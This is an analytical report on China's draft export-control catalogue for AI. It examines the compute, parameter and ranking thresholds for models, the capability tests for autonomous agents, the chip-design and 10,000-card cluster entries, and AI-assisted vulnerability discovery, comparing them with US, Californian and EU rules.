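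Once a model leaves the top ten, the ranking test no longer applies to it, even if officials don't amend the catalogue. The exporter still has to check the other tests. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters would no longer need an export licence if it met neither the compute nor the data test, but one with 2.4 trillion still would.

The test also depends on a model having a public score. A company could secretly train a very strong model with 1.5 trillion parameters and sell the weights abroad before anyone had evaluated it. On a literal reading, the model would have no rank, so it could not be in the top ten. Anonymous testing can also hide a model from officials. A model called Owl Alpha was fourth on OpenRouter in late June before Meituan revealed that it was a test version of LongCat-2.0. The developer knows which anonymous model is its own, but an official who searches a leaderboard for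 the company's name won't find it. The ministries could close both gaps by letting officials commission their own evaluation of an unreleased model.

### Whether compute tracks capability

A compute threshold is easy to state, but the capability it represents rises as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) uses results from many tests to place models on a single scale of capability. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability with roughly a sixth of the compute after 12 months.

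If that rate held, matching the capability of a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in October 2026 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in October 2028. The last figure is slightly less than DeepSeek used for the main training run of V3 in 2024. The rate is estimated from past results and could slow. It also describes progress in general, so a company that did not know the latest methods would not get the full benefit. But even a threefold improvement each year would cut the compute needed to a ninth within two years.

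DeepSeek-V4-Pro is already a strong model that falls well below the compute threshold. 荣 ranks it in the global top ten, although its main training run used less than a tenth of the threshold compute.

Compute still matters, because a company that trains the same kind of model with more compute will generally get a better one. The company also needs compute for the many experiments it runs before the final training run, but the export threshold, at least on its most natural reading, counts only the compute that went into one model.

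The parameter threshold is an even looser guide to capability. The example model above, with 50 billion active parameters, would not become 40 times as capable if its developer used all two trillion for every token. The total parameter count mostly indicates how much a model can store and how much memory a buyer needs to run it. It also stays fixed as newer models improve. ERNIE 5.0 will still have 2.4 trillion parameters in 2029, even if dozens of smaller models outperform it by then.

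Over time, fixed thresholds can keep covering models that are no longer advanced and miss newer ones that perform better but fall below the thresholds. The ranking test covers those newer models if they have a public score in the top ten. It does not exempt the older ones, because meeting any one test is enough to require a licence. A model with two trillion parameters still needs a licence even if it falls to fiftieth place. Only the ministries can correct this, by raising the figure or removing the entry. Their promise to take outdated technology off the list suggests that they expect to do so, but they have not published a timetable.

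### Compute thresholds elsewhere

China's ministry says it consulted international practice when drafting the controls. The 10²⁶ figure had already appeared in several American rules, beginning with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models above that threshold.

The closest precedent is the AI diffusion framework, an American rule that Washington dropped in May 2025. Like the Chinese draft, it would have required a licence to export certain model weights. But the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule excluded closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and all models with open weights.

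| Rule | Compute figure | Other ways for a model to come under the rule | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft | 10²⁶ | Size, ranking or important data | Licence to export core technology |
| US weight control, withdrawn in 2025 | 10²⁶ | None in the basic threshold | Licence to export closed weights |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | None | Safety and reporting duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Designation by the European Commission | Safety and reporting duties |

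If China had copied only the American threshold, ERNIE 5.0 and the other three models in 荣's comparison would probably have remained free to export. The size and ranking tests make the draft apply to the current generation of Chinese models. The two-trillion-parameter threshold also suits an industry that builds very large models but activates only a small part of each at a time. An American-style compute test would leave nearly all of that industry's models unrestricted.

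California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, uses the same compute figure to decide which developers have transparency and safety duties. Developers of models above it must publish transparency information and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law does not restrict sending weights abroad. It defines how to count compute more precisely than the published Chinese wording does. The total covers the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and includes both integer and floating-point operations. A state agency must review each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definition needs updating.

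The European Union's AI Act sets its figure at 10²⁵, ten times lower. Above that level, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission may consider the number of parameters and the results of capability tests. The Chinese draft uses the same kinds of evidence as separate criteria. The Act also requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

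The example model was trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and far below the Chinese one. If a Chinese developer wanted to supply its weights to a customer in Germany, the developer would have European safety duties because of the model's training compute and would need a Chinese licence because of its size. If the model instead had 1.9 trillion parameters and ranked outside the top ten, with the same training compute, the European duties would still apply, but the developer would need a Chinese licence only if it had trained the model on important data.

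## When an autonomous agent would be restricted

A company may need a licence to export its agent technology even if the model inside the agent is small enough to export freely. Entry 266505X restricts agent technology based on what the agent can do. It sets four tests, one in each row of the table, and technology that meets every figure in any one row needs a licence.

| Test | Scale | Performance |
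|---|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into at least 20 subtasks | 80% decomposition accuracy and 90% subtask success |
| Coordination | At least 60 agents working at once | At most twice a single agent's completion time, and 85% agreement |
| Tool use | At least 200 third-party tools | 90% selection accuracy, and 90% success when combining three or more |
| Real-time decisions | At least 10 controlled units, and either 20-step decisions or 10 agents at once | Complex decisions within 200 milliseconds, and better than 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks |

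These figures come from 荣. Token Runner, which quotes the annex, confirms the minimum numbers of subtasks, agents and tools in the first three rows. The percentages, the time limits and the whole real-time test come only from 荣's article, so an exporter should check them against the annex. Neither account mentions a prescribed way to measure any of these figures.

### Planning a long task

The planning test describes the sort of agent companies sell for office work. 中国经济周刊's *“全民养虾”退潮！龙虾“凉”了，但智能体更火了* (2026), a magazine article on the Chinese agent market, gives an example from the software company TRS. Its agent for a financial institution finds faulty records, fills in missing fields, grades data quality and produces a catalogue. A TRS vice-president told the magazine that the agent needs two days for the first pass of a cleaning job that used to take three people a month.

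An agent could pass this test and still fail at most long tasks. Suppose that it splits a task into 20 subtasks and completes each with 90% probability, and that a failure at one step doesn't change the odds at the others. The chance of completing all 20 is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The agent would finish about one task in eight. It would need a subtask success rate of 96.6% to finish half of them, and 99.5% to finish nine in ten. The entry treats all three agents alike, although only the last would be much use without supervision.

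The 80% figure for decomposition accuracy lowers the minimum further. If it means that four in five plans are sound, the agent in the example would finish just under 10% of its tasks. It could also mean that 16 of the 20 subtasks in a typical plan are correct, in which case most plans would contain several mistakes.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in China in March 2026, often stalled or lost track of what it was doing when a chain of tasks grew long or crossed several computer systems, according to 中国经济周刊. By June many users had deleted it. The magazine gives no success rates, so its account doesn't show whether OpenClaw would have reached 90% per subtask.

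In practice, failures tend to cluster in hard tasks. An agent might complete every subtask in 80% of its tasks and only half the subtasks in the rest. Its average would again be 90%, but it would finish about 80% of its tasks instead of 12%. Measuring how often each agent completes the whole task would show the difference between them.

### Coordinating many agents

Some jobs are too big for one agent. A law firm with 6,000 contracts to check could use a coordinating program to give 100 to each of 60 agents and merge the results.

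The time limit of twice the single agent's time makes more sense if each of the 60 agents has its own full-sized share of work than if the group divides up one agent's job. A group dividing up one job should finish sooner than a single agent, so the limit would be very easy to meet. If each agent has a full-sized share, the group does 60 agents' work in at most double the time, or at least 30 times as much per hour as one agent. On that reading, the limit restricts how much time the agents can lose waiting for one another.

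"Agreement" might mean that 51 of the 60 agents reach the same answer, or that the agents' results are free of contradictions in 85% of cases. Either way, it measures consistency, not accuracy. Sixty copies of one model will share many of the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

Commercial products already work at this scale. Moonshot said in January 2026 that its Kimi K2.5 model could direct up to 100 subordinate agents and that the group could finish some jobs 4.5 times faster than a single agent. A group of 100 exceeds the entry's count, and the speedup easily meets its time limit if the group and the single agent do the same job. Moonshot did not publish an agreement rate as the entry defines it.

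Linking agents from different companies is much harder. In 崔's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026), 敖立, a vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, says such links are still at the technical verification stage. The published wording doesn't require the 60 agents to have different makers. If the ministries added that condition, few products, if any, would meet it.

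### Using outside tools

An agent that books a business trip may need an airline's booking system, a map, a calendar and a payment service. The tool test measures how many such programs the agent can use and how reliably it picks the right one.

The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a "tool". Developers often describe each function of a program to the model separately, so creating, moving and cancelling a calendar entry are three tools. A few dozen services would then be enough to reach 200, whereas an agent would need 200 services if each counted only once.

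The tools must also come from third parties. Alibaba's Qwen app can call on dozens of agents for maps, taxis, shopping and other services, according to 中国经济周刊, but these belong to Alibaba's own group and presumably don't count. By contrast, the agent that Tencent was planning for its messaging app WeChat could use the app's millions of mini-programs, most of them run by outside businesses.

An agent may need permission as well as skill to use a tool. ByteDance's Doubao phone assistant can operate other apps by tapping the screen as a person would. 钛媒体's *算力不再是AI Agent的天花板，生态围墙才是？* reports that many large apps do not allow this, including Pinduoduo, Meituan, DeepSeek, the bank ICBC and 23 apps linked to Alibaba. If only permitted tools count, the same agent could fail the test in China and pass it in a country where app owners are more willing to allow access.

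Of the two percentages in this test, the one for combined tools usually decides the result. An agent that selects the right tool 90% of the time will do so three times in a row only 73% of the time. To succeed at 90% of three-tool jobs, it would need to select the right tool about 96.5% of the time, or notice and correct its errors.

### Fast decisions in games and in combat

The real-time test describes programs like those that play the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a player directs dozens of units while the opponent is also moving. Such a program can learn by playing the game an enormous number of times, and then choose its next action several times a second. An office agent built on a large language model would rarely pass the test, because it usually takes seconds to work out a complex decision.

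荣 places this part of the entry among technologies with both civilian and military uses. In combat, a program that steers ten drones around each other, or towards a moving target, has to decide quickly, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers four metres in 200 milliseconds. Command software that moves simulated forces in a war game needs similar abilities, though perhaps not the same speed.

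AI had already reached this level of skill by 2019, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar rose above 99.8% of ranked human players of StarCraft II. An earlier version, which beat two professionals in December 2018, took about 350 milliseconds on average to react, so it would have been too slow to pass the Chinese test. However, reaction time depends partly on hardware, so the same program could pass on a faster machine.

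A good chess program nearly meets the conditions. It controls 16 pieces, looks 20 or more moves ahead on a fast computer, can reply within 200 milliseconds and beats nearly everyone. Only the requirement that the decisions be "dynamic" seems to exclude it, since a chessboard doesn't change while a player is thinking. The final text ought to define "dynamic".

The entry should also specify which humans the program has to beat. It is fairly easy to outplay 90% of everyone who has ever tried a popular game, but much harder to outplay 90% of its professionals. For military software, there may be no human ranking. A war game might serve as the benchmark, because the Chinese word 博弈, translated here as "game", covers any contest between opponents. But a drone swarm controller that nobody has tested against people would have no score. Read literally, the entry would not cover it, and neither would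 the ban on agents for sensitive state uses, which relies on the same figures.

### How an exporter would measure the figures

Anyone with a copy of a model can count its parameters. An agent has no comparable fixed quantity, because its success rate depends on the tasks, the model and the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. According to 虎嗅网's *生产级Agent全景* (2026), most problems in working agents arise in the harness, not the model.

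The first difficulty for an exporter is choosing the tasks. A subtask can be as simple as opening a file or as hard as finding an error in a company's accounts, and nearly any agent would reach 90% on a list of easy ones. Even for a fixed job, the score depends on how many subtasks it is divided into. Take the agent that completes each of 20 subtasks with 90% probability. If its developer grouped the same work into five larger subtasks, the agent would complete each with 66% probability and fail the test, although it would still finish the whole job about 12% of the time, as before.

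The published wording also doesn't specify whether success is judged on the first attempt or the final result. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time on its first attempt will succeed 91% of the time if it notices every failure and gets one retry with the same odds.

A company would also need many trials if its agent's success rate were near the threshold. If an agent completes 88 of 100 subtasks, its true rate could easily be above 90%, because the margin of error is about six percentage points. With 1,000 trials, the margin shrinks to about two points.

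Exporters may be tempted to test their agents on unusually hard tasks, because a low score saves them a licence application. Officials could compare the result with the success rates in the company's advertising, since companies normally choose tests that make their products look good.

Better testing can't solve the problem of which model to test with. Suppose a company in Hangzhou sells a harness without a model, and customers connect whichever one they like. The agent completes 86% of its subtasks with a cheap model and 93% with an expensive American one. If the exporter tests with the best model available, as a cautious one would, a new release from an American laboratory could immediately bring unchanged Chinese software under the controls. If an exporter tests only with the model it supplies, a buyer can import a harness that falls below the threshold and switch to a better model the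 next day.

Test results also change over time. 孙 (2026), in *从场景到组织*, an article on how companies adopt agents, observes that agents are still unreliable and that the ways they fail change with each new version of the model. A test from March may therefore poorly predict how an agent exported from China in June will behave.

China has begun to write standards for agents, which could eventually supply a common test. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026) describes eight national guidance documents on connecting agents, the first of their kind in the country. They cover topics such as identity, how agents describe their abilities, how they find and interact with one another, and how they call tools. The documents could help officials decide what counts as a tool, but they don't establish how often an agent uses tools correctly.

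Another candidate is the Internet Society of China's *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求* (2025), an industry standard on the abilities that agents need in particular applications. It took effect in January 2026. Neither 荣 nor Token Runner connects entry 266505X to any of these standards.

Until the ministries choose a method, an exporter can support its own assessment by keeping the tasks, the versions of the model and the harness, the number of retries allowed, and the logs. Without these records, a statement that the agent scored 87% would be weak evidence, because another engineer could not repeat the test.

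### Whether the thresholds pick out an elite

The ministry's spokesperson called the scope of the controls precise and limited, in answers that 新华网 reproduced. For agents, that is hard to reconcile with current performance. 孙 reports that leading models now score above 80% on the main software-engineering benchmarks and can keep track of a task for hours or days. These benchmarks generally score whole jobs, such as repairing a fault in a large program. If a job took 20 independent steps, an agent would need to succeed at nearly 99% of the steps to complete 80% of the jobs, which is well above the 90% that the planning test requires.

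Software is a favourable field for agents. 虎嗅网 points out that a programming agent has clear information and a full set of tools, its results are easy to check, and it can undo its mistakes. An agent that works across a hospital's old record systems has few of these advantages and could do much worse with the same model.

Even so, the planning test seems to describe any competent commercial agent in late 2026. Moonshot's published figures suggest that the same is true of the coordination test. The tool test may be somewhat harder to meet because it requires agents to combine tools reliably, but using 200 tools is no longer unusual. The real-time test covers far fewer products, mainly because few companies build that kind of system.

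The ministries could narrow the entry without changing its figures by attaching a demanding set of test tasks. They may have had such a set in mind when they wrote the entry. Without one, a company reading the wording cautiously would conclude that many ordinary office agents need a licence.

The figures will also become easier to reach. China Daily's *AI agents being given greater autonomy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has unveiled a new architecture meant to let agents carry out complex tasks more independently. The entry on large models includes a global top-ten test, which adjusts as the field advances. The figures for agents are fixed, except for the comparison with human players, who are unlikely to improve as fast as the software.

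### Which Chinese products might need a licence

The ministry has not named any agent that the entry would cover. 荣 thinks it could cover the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transferred the technology abroad or installed it there for customers. 荣 doesn't name the products, but 中国经济周刊 lists several that fit the description: Tencent's WorkBuddy, Moonshot's Kimi Claw and Zhipu's AutoClaw. It also lists YonClaw, from Yonyou, a business-software company that 荣 doesn't mention.

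The evidence for including these companies is thin. 荣 infers their exposure from the type of product they sell and gives no subtask success rates, agreement rates or tool scores for any of them. The same is true of Manus, the agent that Beijing stopped Meta from buying, which 荣 treats as one reason for the new rules. The case is strongest for Moonshot because it has advertised well over 60 agents.

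For the real-time test, 荣 names NetEase's Fuxi laboratory, Tencent's Juewu and the start-up Qiyuan. The article says their programs are better than 99% of top professional players at games such as StarCraft II and Honor of Kings, but it cites no match records and doesn't check whether the programs meet the other conditions.

In a public trial that Tencent's researchers described in 2020, the company's Juewu program won 97.7% of about 642,000 games of Honor of Kings. Juewu therefore probably meets the criterion for performance against human players, although the share of games won is not the same as the share of players beaten. It is less clear whether Juewu meets the criterion for the number of controlled units. A team in Honor of Kings has five heroes, so a program that plays a whole team controls five units, not ten, unless the ministries count the minor creatures that some heroes summon.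 A StarCraft program would control enough units to meet this criterion.

荣 expects games to remain free to export, in line with the ministry's rule that products made with a listed technology are not covered. The control would apply to the decision-making engine. A studio could sell its game in Brazil with a very strong computer opponent, but would need a licence to give a Brazilian partner the engine's code and training methods for use in another game.

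## Chip design and computing-cluster technologies that would need a licence

The draft catalogue would require a Chinese company to get a licence to sell the design of an advanced chip abroad, but not to sell finished AI chips. It restricts the design of AI processors, flash memory and working memory in separate entries. It also restricts the know-how for linking 10,000 or more accelerator cards (the circuit boards that hold AI processors) so that they work as a single machine.

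### The three chip entries

荣 describes the conditions for all three entries together. Design technology would need a licence if it is fairly advanced, for example if the chip is made with a process of 14 nanometres or below, can do floating-point arithmetic, or relies on advanced packaging or bonding.

Two other reports help to match these features to the entries. Global Times lists the design of 2.5D and 3D AI chips and of 3D flash memory as restricted. Downing (2026), in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, reports that wafer bonding for 3D flash would need a licence and that the rule also covers DRAM, the standard working memory. The table puts each feature under the entry where it makes most sense, and an exporter should check these placements against Annex 1.

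| Entry | Features that probably apply | Chinese companies in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Processor design | 14 nanometres or below, floating-point arithmetic, 2.5D or 3D packaging | Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon, Horizon |
| Flash memory design | 3D structure, wafer bonding | YMTC |
| Working-memory design | Advanced packaging or bonding, perhaps a process size | CXMT |

The annex also has to specify whether a design needs a licence if it has just one of these features, or only if it has several. If one is enough, the processor entry is very broad, because nearly every modern processor can do floating-point arithmetic. 荣 considers the threshold fairly low and expects it to cover Horizon, which makes chips for cars. But Global Times mentions only 2.5D and 3D designs, and Chan only "some" AI processing chips, which suggests that a design must meet several conditions. A company licensing out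 a 12-nanometre chip in an ordinary package would need approval if process size is enough on its own, but not if the entry also requires advanced packaging.

### Process size and floating-point arithmetic

A process is a factory's method for making chips, and the industry labels each generation in nanometres. The number once measured part of a transistor, the tiny switch used to build circuits. It is now mostly a name, but processes with smaller numbers still fit more transistors into the same area and usually produce chips that use less energy per calculation. This saves a lot of electricity in a data centre with thousands of processors.

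Factories have made 16- and 14-nanometre chips in volume for more than ten years, and these chips are common in smartphones, cars and high-speed optical links, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an Economic Observer newspaper article on Chinese chip orders.

The number is a label, so it makes an awkward legal threshold. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC sells a 16-nanometre process that is broadly comparable to its rivals' 14-nanometre ones. Read literally, the condition would cover a design for a rival's factory but not a similar design for TSMC's.

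A design may also have no process size yet. Engineers first describe a chip's logic in code and only later turn that code into a layout for a particular factory. The code may contain most of what a buyer wants, but until someone chooses a factory, it is unclear whether the code "uses" a 14-nanometre process.

Floating-point arithmetic matters mainly for training. A floating-point number stores its digits and the position of the decimal point separately, so it can represent both very large and very small values. An eight-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If these cover the range from −1 to 1 evenly, they are about 0.008 apart, and rounding would erase a change of 0.0001 to one of a model's weights. Training consists of huge numbers of such small changes. Rounding affects a finished model much less, so many chips in phones and cars run models mostly with integers.

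The condition therefore helps separate chips that can train a model from chips that can only run one. The test is loose because an ordinary laptop's processor also does floating-point arithmetic. Published accounts of the Chinese draft give no minimum speed, whereas American chip controls have used performance figures since 2022.

### Packaging and bonding

Packaging connects a bare chip to the rest of the machine. In 2.5D packaging, several chips sit side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. In 3D packaging, the chips are stacked. Both methods shorten the distance between a processor and its memory and allow many more connections.

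AI processors need these connections because they spend much of their time waiting for data. To produce one token, a processor has to read all of the model's active parameters. A model with 50 billion active parameters at one byte each requires reading 50 gigabytes per token. Memory that delivers one terabyte a second would limit the processor to 20 tokens a second for a single user. Memory four times as fast would allow 80, even if the processor calculated no faster.

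Bonding joins chips, or whole wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make many chips at once), so closely that current can pass directly between them. It is useful in making flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off and which data centres use to store training data and checkpoints. A 3D flash chip stacks its storage cells in many layers and needs control circuits to read and write them. If a factory makes both on one wafer, the heat needed for the cells can damage the circuits. YMTC avoids this by making the cells and circuits on separate wafers and then bonding the wafers face to face.

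Foreign companies appear to want this technology. Downing reports that the draft could threaten YMTC's patent-licensing deals with Samsung and SK hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers.

Whether the draft covers those deals depends on how the ministries treat patents. The draft excludes technology in the public domain, and part of the bonding method is already public because patent offices publish the inventions they protect. But the existing Regulations count a patent licence as a technology export, and the Korean companies would be paying for the right to use the method, which publication does not give them. If the exclusion applies to published patents, YMTC would need approval only for unpublished know-how supplied with the licence.

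DRAM, a computer's working memory, loses its data without power but is much faster than flash. Leading AI processors use stacks of DRAM, known as high-bandwidth memory, placed beside the processor in a 2.5D package. The 14-nanometre figure would be a poor fit for the products of CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, because memory makers measure their processes differently. The research firm TechInsights put CXMT's newest DRAM at about 16 nanometres in early 2025, so a 14-nanometre limit would not have covered the most advanced DRAM in China. The American rules of October 2022 avoided this problem by setting separate limits of 16 or 14 nanometres for certain processors, 18 nanometres for DRAM and 128 layers for flash.

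Stacking is especially valuable to Chinese companies because it can partly replace a better manufacturing process. ZeR0 (2026), in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文*, reproduces a paper by 何庭波, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business. 何庭波 argues that once processes passed seven nanometres, shrinking transistors brought smaller gains, and companies without the best lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, reached the limits sooner. Huawei instead spread a phone chip's circuits over vertically stacked layers, which raised transistor density by 55% without a new process and cut power use by 41% at the same performance.

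To copy the result, a rival would need details missing from the published paper, including how to align two wafers, how flat to make them, and how much heat and pressure to apply. Companies generally keep such settings secret.

### Designs and finished chips

According to 荣, companies could no longer freely sell or transfer chip design drawings, intellectual property or customised production plans abroad. Finished chips could still be exported freely, and Downing notes that the same is true of solid-state drives, the storage devices built from flash chips.

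A foreign buyer can learn something from a finished chip by taking it apart and photographing its layers. But turning the photographs into a usable design is slow and expensive for a chip with billions of transistors, and the photographs show little about how the factory bonded the layers. The control on designs can therefore protect a good deal of technical knowledge even though the chips are on sale.

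荣 thinks the main target is the joint venture. A foreign company might offer money and a factory, ask its Chinese partner to contribute designs, and end up with the technology. Global Times quotes a similar argument from the trade professor 崔凡 (Cui Fan), who says updates to the catalogue can keep China's cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others.

Chinese chip companies also send designs abroad for ordinary manufacturing. The Economic Observer explains that most of them own no factory and rely on TSMC, Samsung or a mainland manufacturer to make their chips. The ministry plans automatic licences for Chinese companies that have chips made abroad, although an American rule of November 2026 has made it harder to use foreign factories for designs at 16 nanometres and below.

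### What counts as a 10,000-card cluster

For computing clusters, 荣 gives a threshold of 10,000 accelerator cards and lists four controlled technologies: high-speed interconnects, fault-tolerant training, communication scheduling and mixed-chip clusters. The article gives no figures for speed, reliability or efficiency, though Annex 1 may include them.

Cards are easy to count, but their computing power varies so much that 10,000 old ones could have less than 3,000 new ones. A seller can also stay just below the threshold. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei system that links 384 AI processors. If each processor counts as one card, 26 of these systems contain 9,984 cards and fall below the threshold, while 27 contain 10,368 and exceed it.

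It also matters whether the threshold counts the cards a customer installs or the cards the technology can handle. The same management software might run 2,000 cards for one customer and 20,000 for another. If only installed cards counted, the smaller customer could receive the source code without a licence and add more cards later.

### Why large clusters are hard to run

No single card can train a large model in a reasonable time, so a cluster divides the work. The cards must constantly exchange results and wait for data from one another. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026) cites Huawei simulations of a 100,000-card cluster in which communication took over 40% of the training time and often less than 30% of the theoretical computing capacity did useful work. *以灵衢互联为核心，打造集群与超节点协同的新计算架构* (Huawei, 2026) puts the useful share at about 20% in conventional clusters of that size.

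Huawei published the lower figure while launching a network meant to improve it, so it had a reason to make conventional clusters look bad. Smaller clusters can do better. ByteDance and Peking University reported that their training system used about 55% of the capacity of 12,288 Nvidia graphics processors (summarised in Adrian, 2025, *Training Large Models Across 10,000+ GPUs*). They published the system's design, so a foreign company can copy the published design without a licence.

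**High-speed interconnects.** The links between chips and servers need to carry a lot of data and respond quickly. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chosen groups of parameters may be on cards in different servers, so each layer can require a round trip across the network. Over 60 layers, round trips of seven microseconds would add 420 microseconds of waiting. Huawei says its Lingqu interconnect cuts the round trip from seven microseconds to two, which would reduce the total to 120 microseconds.

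Sugon, another Chinese supplier, has worked on reducing the same delay by letting the accelerator instruct the network card directly instead of going through the server's main processor. 李 (2026), in *攻克大模型算力互联关键技术，国产 IBGDA 实现规模化落地*, reports that Sugon tested this on a 100,000-card cluster and that a message crosses three switches in less than a microsecond. Nvidia introduced the technique, and 李 describes Sugon's network as matching an Nvidia product. The know-how would therefore be most useful to a buyer that cannot get Nvidia's equipment or does not want to depend on it.

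**Fault-tolerant training.** Failures are frequent in a large cluster because it contains so many processors, even if each one fails only once in several years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per processor, a cluster of 10,000 would stop about every five hours and one of 100,000 about every 30 minutes. If the larger cluster saved its work once an hour, it would reach the next save without a failure only about one time in seven.

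The software therefore has to save progress quickly, find the faulty part and bring in a spare without restarting everything. Chinese engineers have a lot of experience working with less mature hardware. *Cloud-based intelligent computing center ten-thousand card cluster innovation and practice*, a Chinese journal article, describes a cluster of 18,432 Chinese-made cards and lists immature domestic technology among the problems its builders faced. The builders halved the time needed to resume from a checkpoint.

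**Communication scheduling.** A scheduler decides when each message leaves and which route it takes. An ordinary cloud network carries millions of small, unrelated messages, so spreading them at random works well. Training traffic differs in ways that make the load hard to balance, as Zhai, Cao and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud explain in *Towards Network Infrastructure Research for the Era of Large Language Models*.

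Suppose that eight servers each send one very large message at the same moment and the network assigns the messages at random to eight links. The chance that every message gets its own link is:

8! ÷ 8⁸ ≈ 0.0024

In almost every case, at least two messages share a link and slow each other down while other cards wait. A good scheduler uses advance information about transfers to separate them before they start. The builders of the 18,432-card cluster say they kept the imbalance between links below 10%.

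**Mixed-chip clusters.** If a cluster splits work equally between two kinds of chip, one twice as fast as the other, the faster chips are idle half the time. The operator can fix this by giving the faster chips two-thirds of the work, but the two kinds may also round numbers differently and need different software. Chinese operators probably have more reason than most to solve these problems, since many cannot buy enough chips of one type.

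The word "mixed" needs a definition. Huawei uses the Chinese term for its links between ordinary processors, AI processors, memory and storage. Nearly every AI server combines an ordinary processor with accelerators, so under that meaning the entry would cover almost any large cluster. A narrower definition could cover only clusters that combine different kinds of accelerator.

### Selling a complete centre to a Gulf buyer

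Suppose a company in Jinan agrees to build a 12,000-card centre for a state-owned buyer in Abu Dhabi. The company will supply the equipment, plan the network, train the buyer's engineers and hand over the source code of the management software.

荣 says a company would need a licence to export a complete hardware and software plan for a centre of this size, for example to the Middle East. The company would also need one to transfer the management system's source code or copyright. The ministry's rule on products suggests the parts of the contract would be treated differently if the company sold them separately.

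| Part of the contract | Catalogue licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, accelerator cards and switches | Probably not | They are finished products |
| Network plan and settings | Probably | They show how to link the cards and schedule traffic |
| Management software without source code | Unclear | It is a product, but it contains listed technology |
| Source code or copyright of the software | Yes | The buyer could study, change and reuse the technology |
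| Training for the buyer's engineers | Depends on the content | Lessons in running the system differ from lessons in building one |

The company would be better off putting the equipment in a separate contract, because a single contract covering both the equipment and the source code would have no effect until the licence for the source code was granted. The company would still have to check whether the equipment is on the dual-use lists.

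The buyer may insist on the code so that its engineers can look for hidden access, repair faults without waiting for the supplier and add cards from another manufacturer. If the ministries refused a licence, the company could offer the working program with a long maintenance contract. It could also let the buyer's experts inspect the code in China, but the ministries might regard that as a transfer too, because the experts would take home some of what they learned.

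Splitting the project into two 6,000-card centres might avoid the threshold, but only if they operate separately. If a fast link lets them train one model together, officials could reasonably count them as one cluster. The company could instead keep ownership and run the centre itself, since the ministry plans to simplify licensing for centres abroad that companies run themselves.

### Guarding know-how while trailing in chips

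China is proposing these restrictions from a weak position in AI hardware. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

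This shortage makes cluster engineering especially valuable inside China. If both sites used the same share of their capacity, Horinger would need about 14 times as long as Colossus 2 for the same training run. If Horinger alone doubled its share, it would need about seven times as long. Better networking and scheduling can make up for part of the shortage, but far from all of it.

Patel and colleagues identify the same Chinese strength. They judge Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 ahead of Nvidia's comparable system on some measures because of its networking, optics and software, even though Nvidia's does 2.6 times as much computing per watt. Chinese suppliers have continued to develop such systems. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that Sugon showed the country's first domestically produced 100,000-card cluster in July, at a conference where almost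 every major supplier presented a system of tightly linked cards.

Leading foreign companies might not gain much from this know-how. The largest American clusters are already bigger than China's, and software written around the faults and delays of Chinese cards would need a lot of changes to suit Nvidia's. A Gulf state buying Chinese cards would benefit more, because the software already fits them. In that case, the licence requirement mainly protects the Chinese supplier's future business, because a customer without the source code has to go back to the supplier for repairs and upgrades.

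The controls would also do little to keep scarce chips in China. A company could still export thousands of finished cards that Chinese laboratories might want, but it would need permission to export a program that can be copied for free. If the ministries were mainly worried about supply, they would have to control the cards.

The commercial case for control is strongest for flash bonding, because two of the world's leading memory makers reportedly want to license it. The case is weaker for a 14-nanometre processor, since leading foreign companies have used much more advanced processes for years. But an old design can still be sensitive if Chinese banks or ministries use the chip, because someone with the full design files could search them for security flaws.

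## Cybersecurity and information-processing items that would need a licence

In its information-processing group, the draft would also require a licence to export AI that helps find weaknesses in software and, according to Global Times, technology that recognises people by their voices. Neither the spokesperson's answers nor the press coverage gives a threshold for either item, so exporters would have to refer to the control points in Annex 1.

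### Finding flaws with AI

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as reading other customers' records. Programmers have used automatic tools to search for these mistakes for decades. Some tools feed a program millions of malformed inputs and record which ones crash it. Others compare the code with a list of known errors. Both kinds raise many false alarms, which an engineer has to check. A language model can do part of this work by reading the code, suggesting where an error might be, writing an input to trigger it and checking the result before trying again.

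The entry's Chinese name translates as "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology", and "assisted" can mean only slight use of AI. The name would fit a system that audits a whole operating system by itself, but also a scanner that finds errors by older methods and uses a small model only to sort the alarms. Unless the control points set a minimum, the entry could cover many ordinary code scanners.

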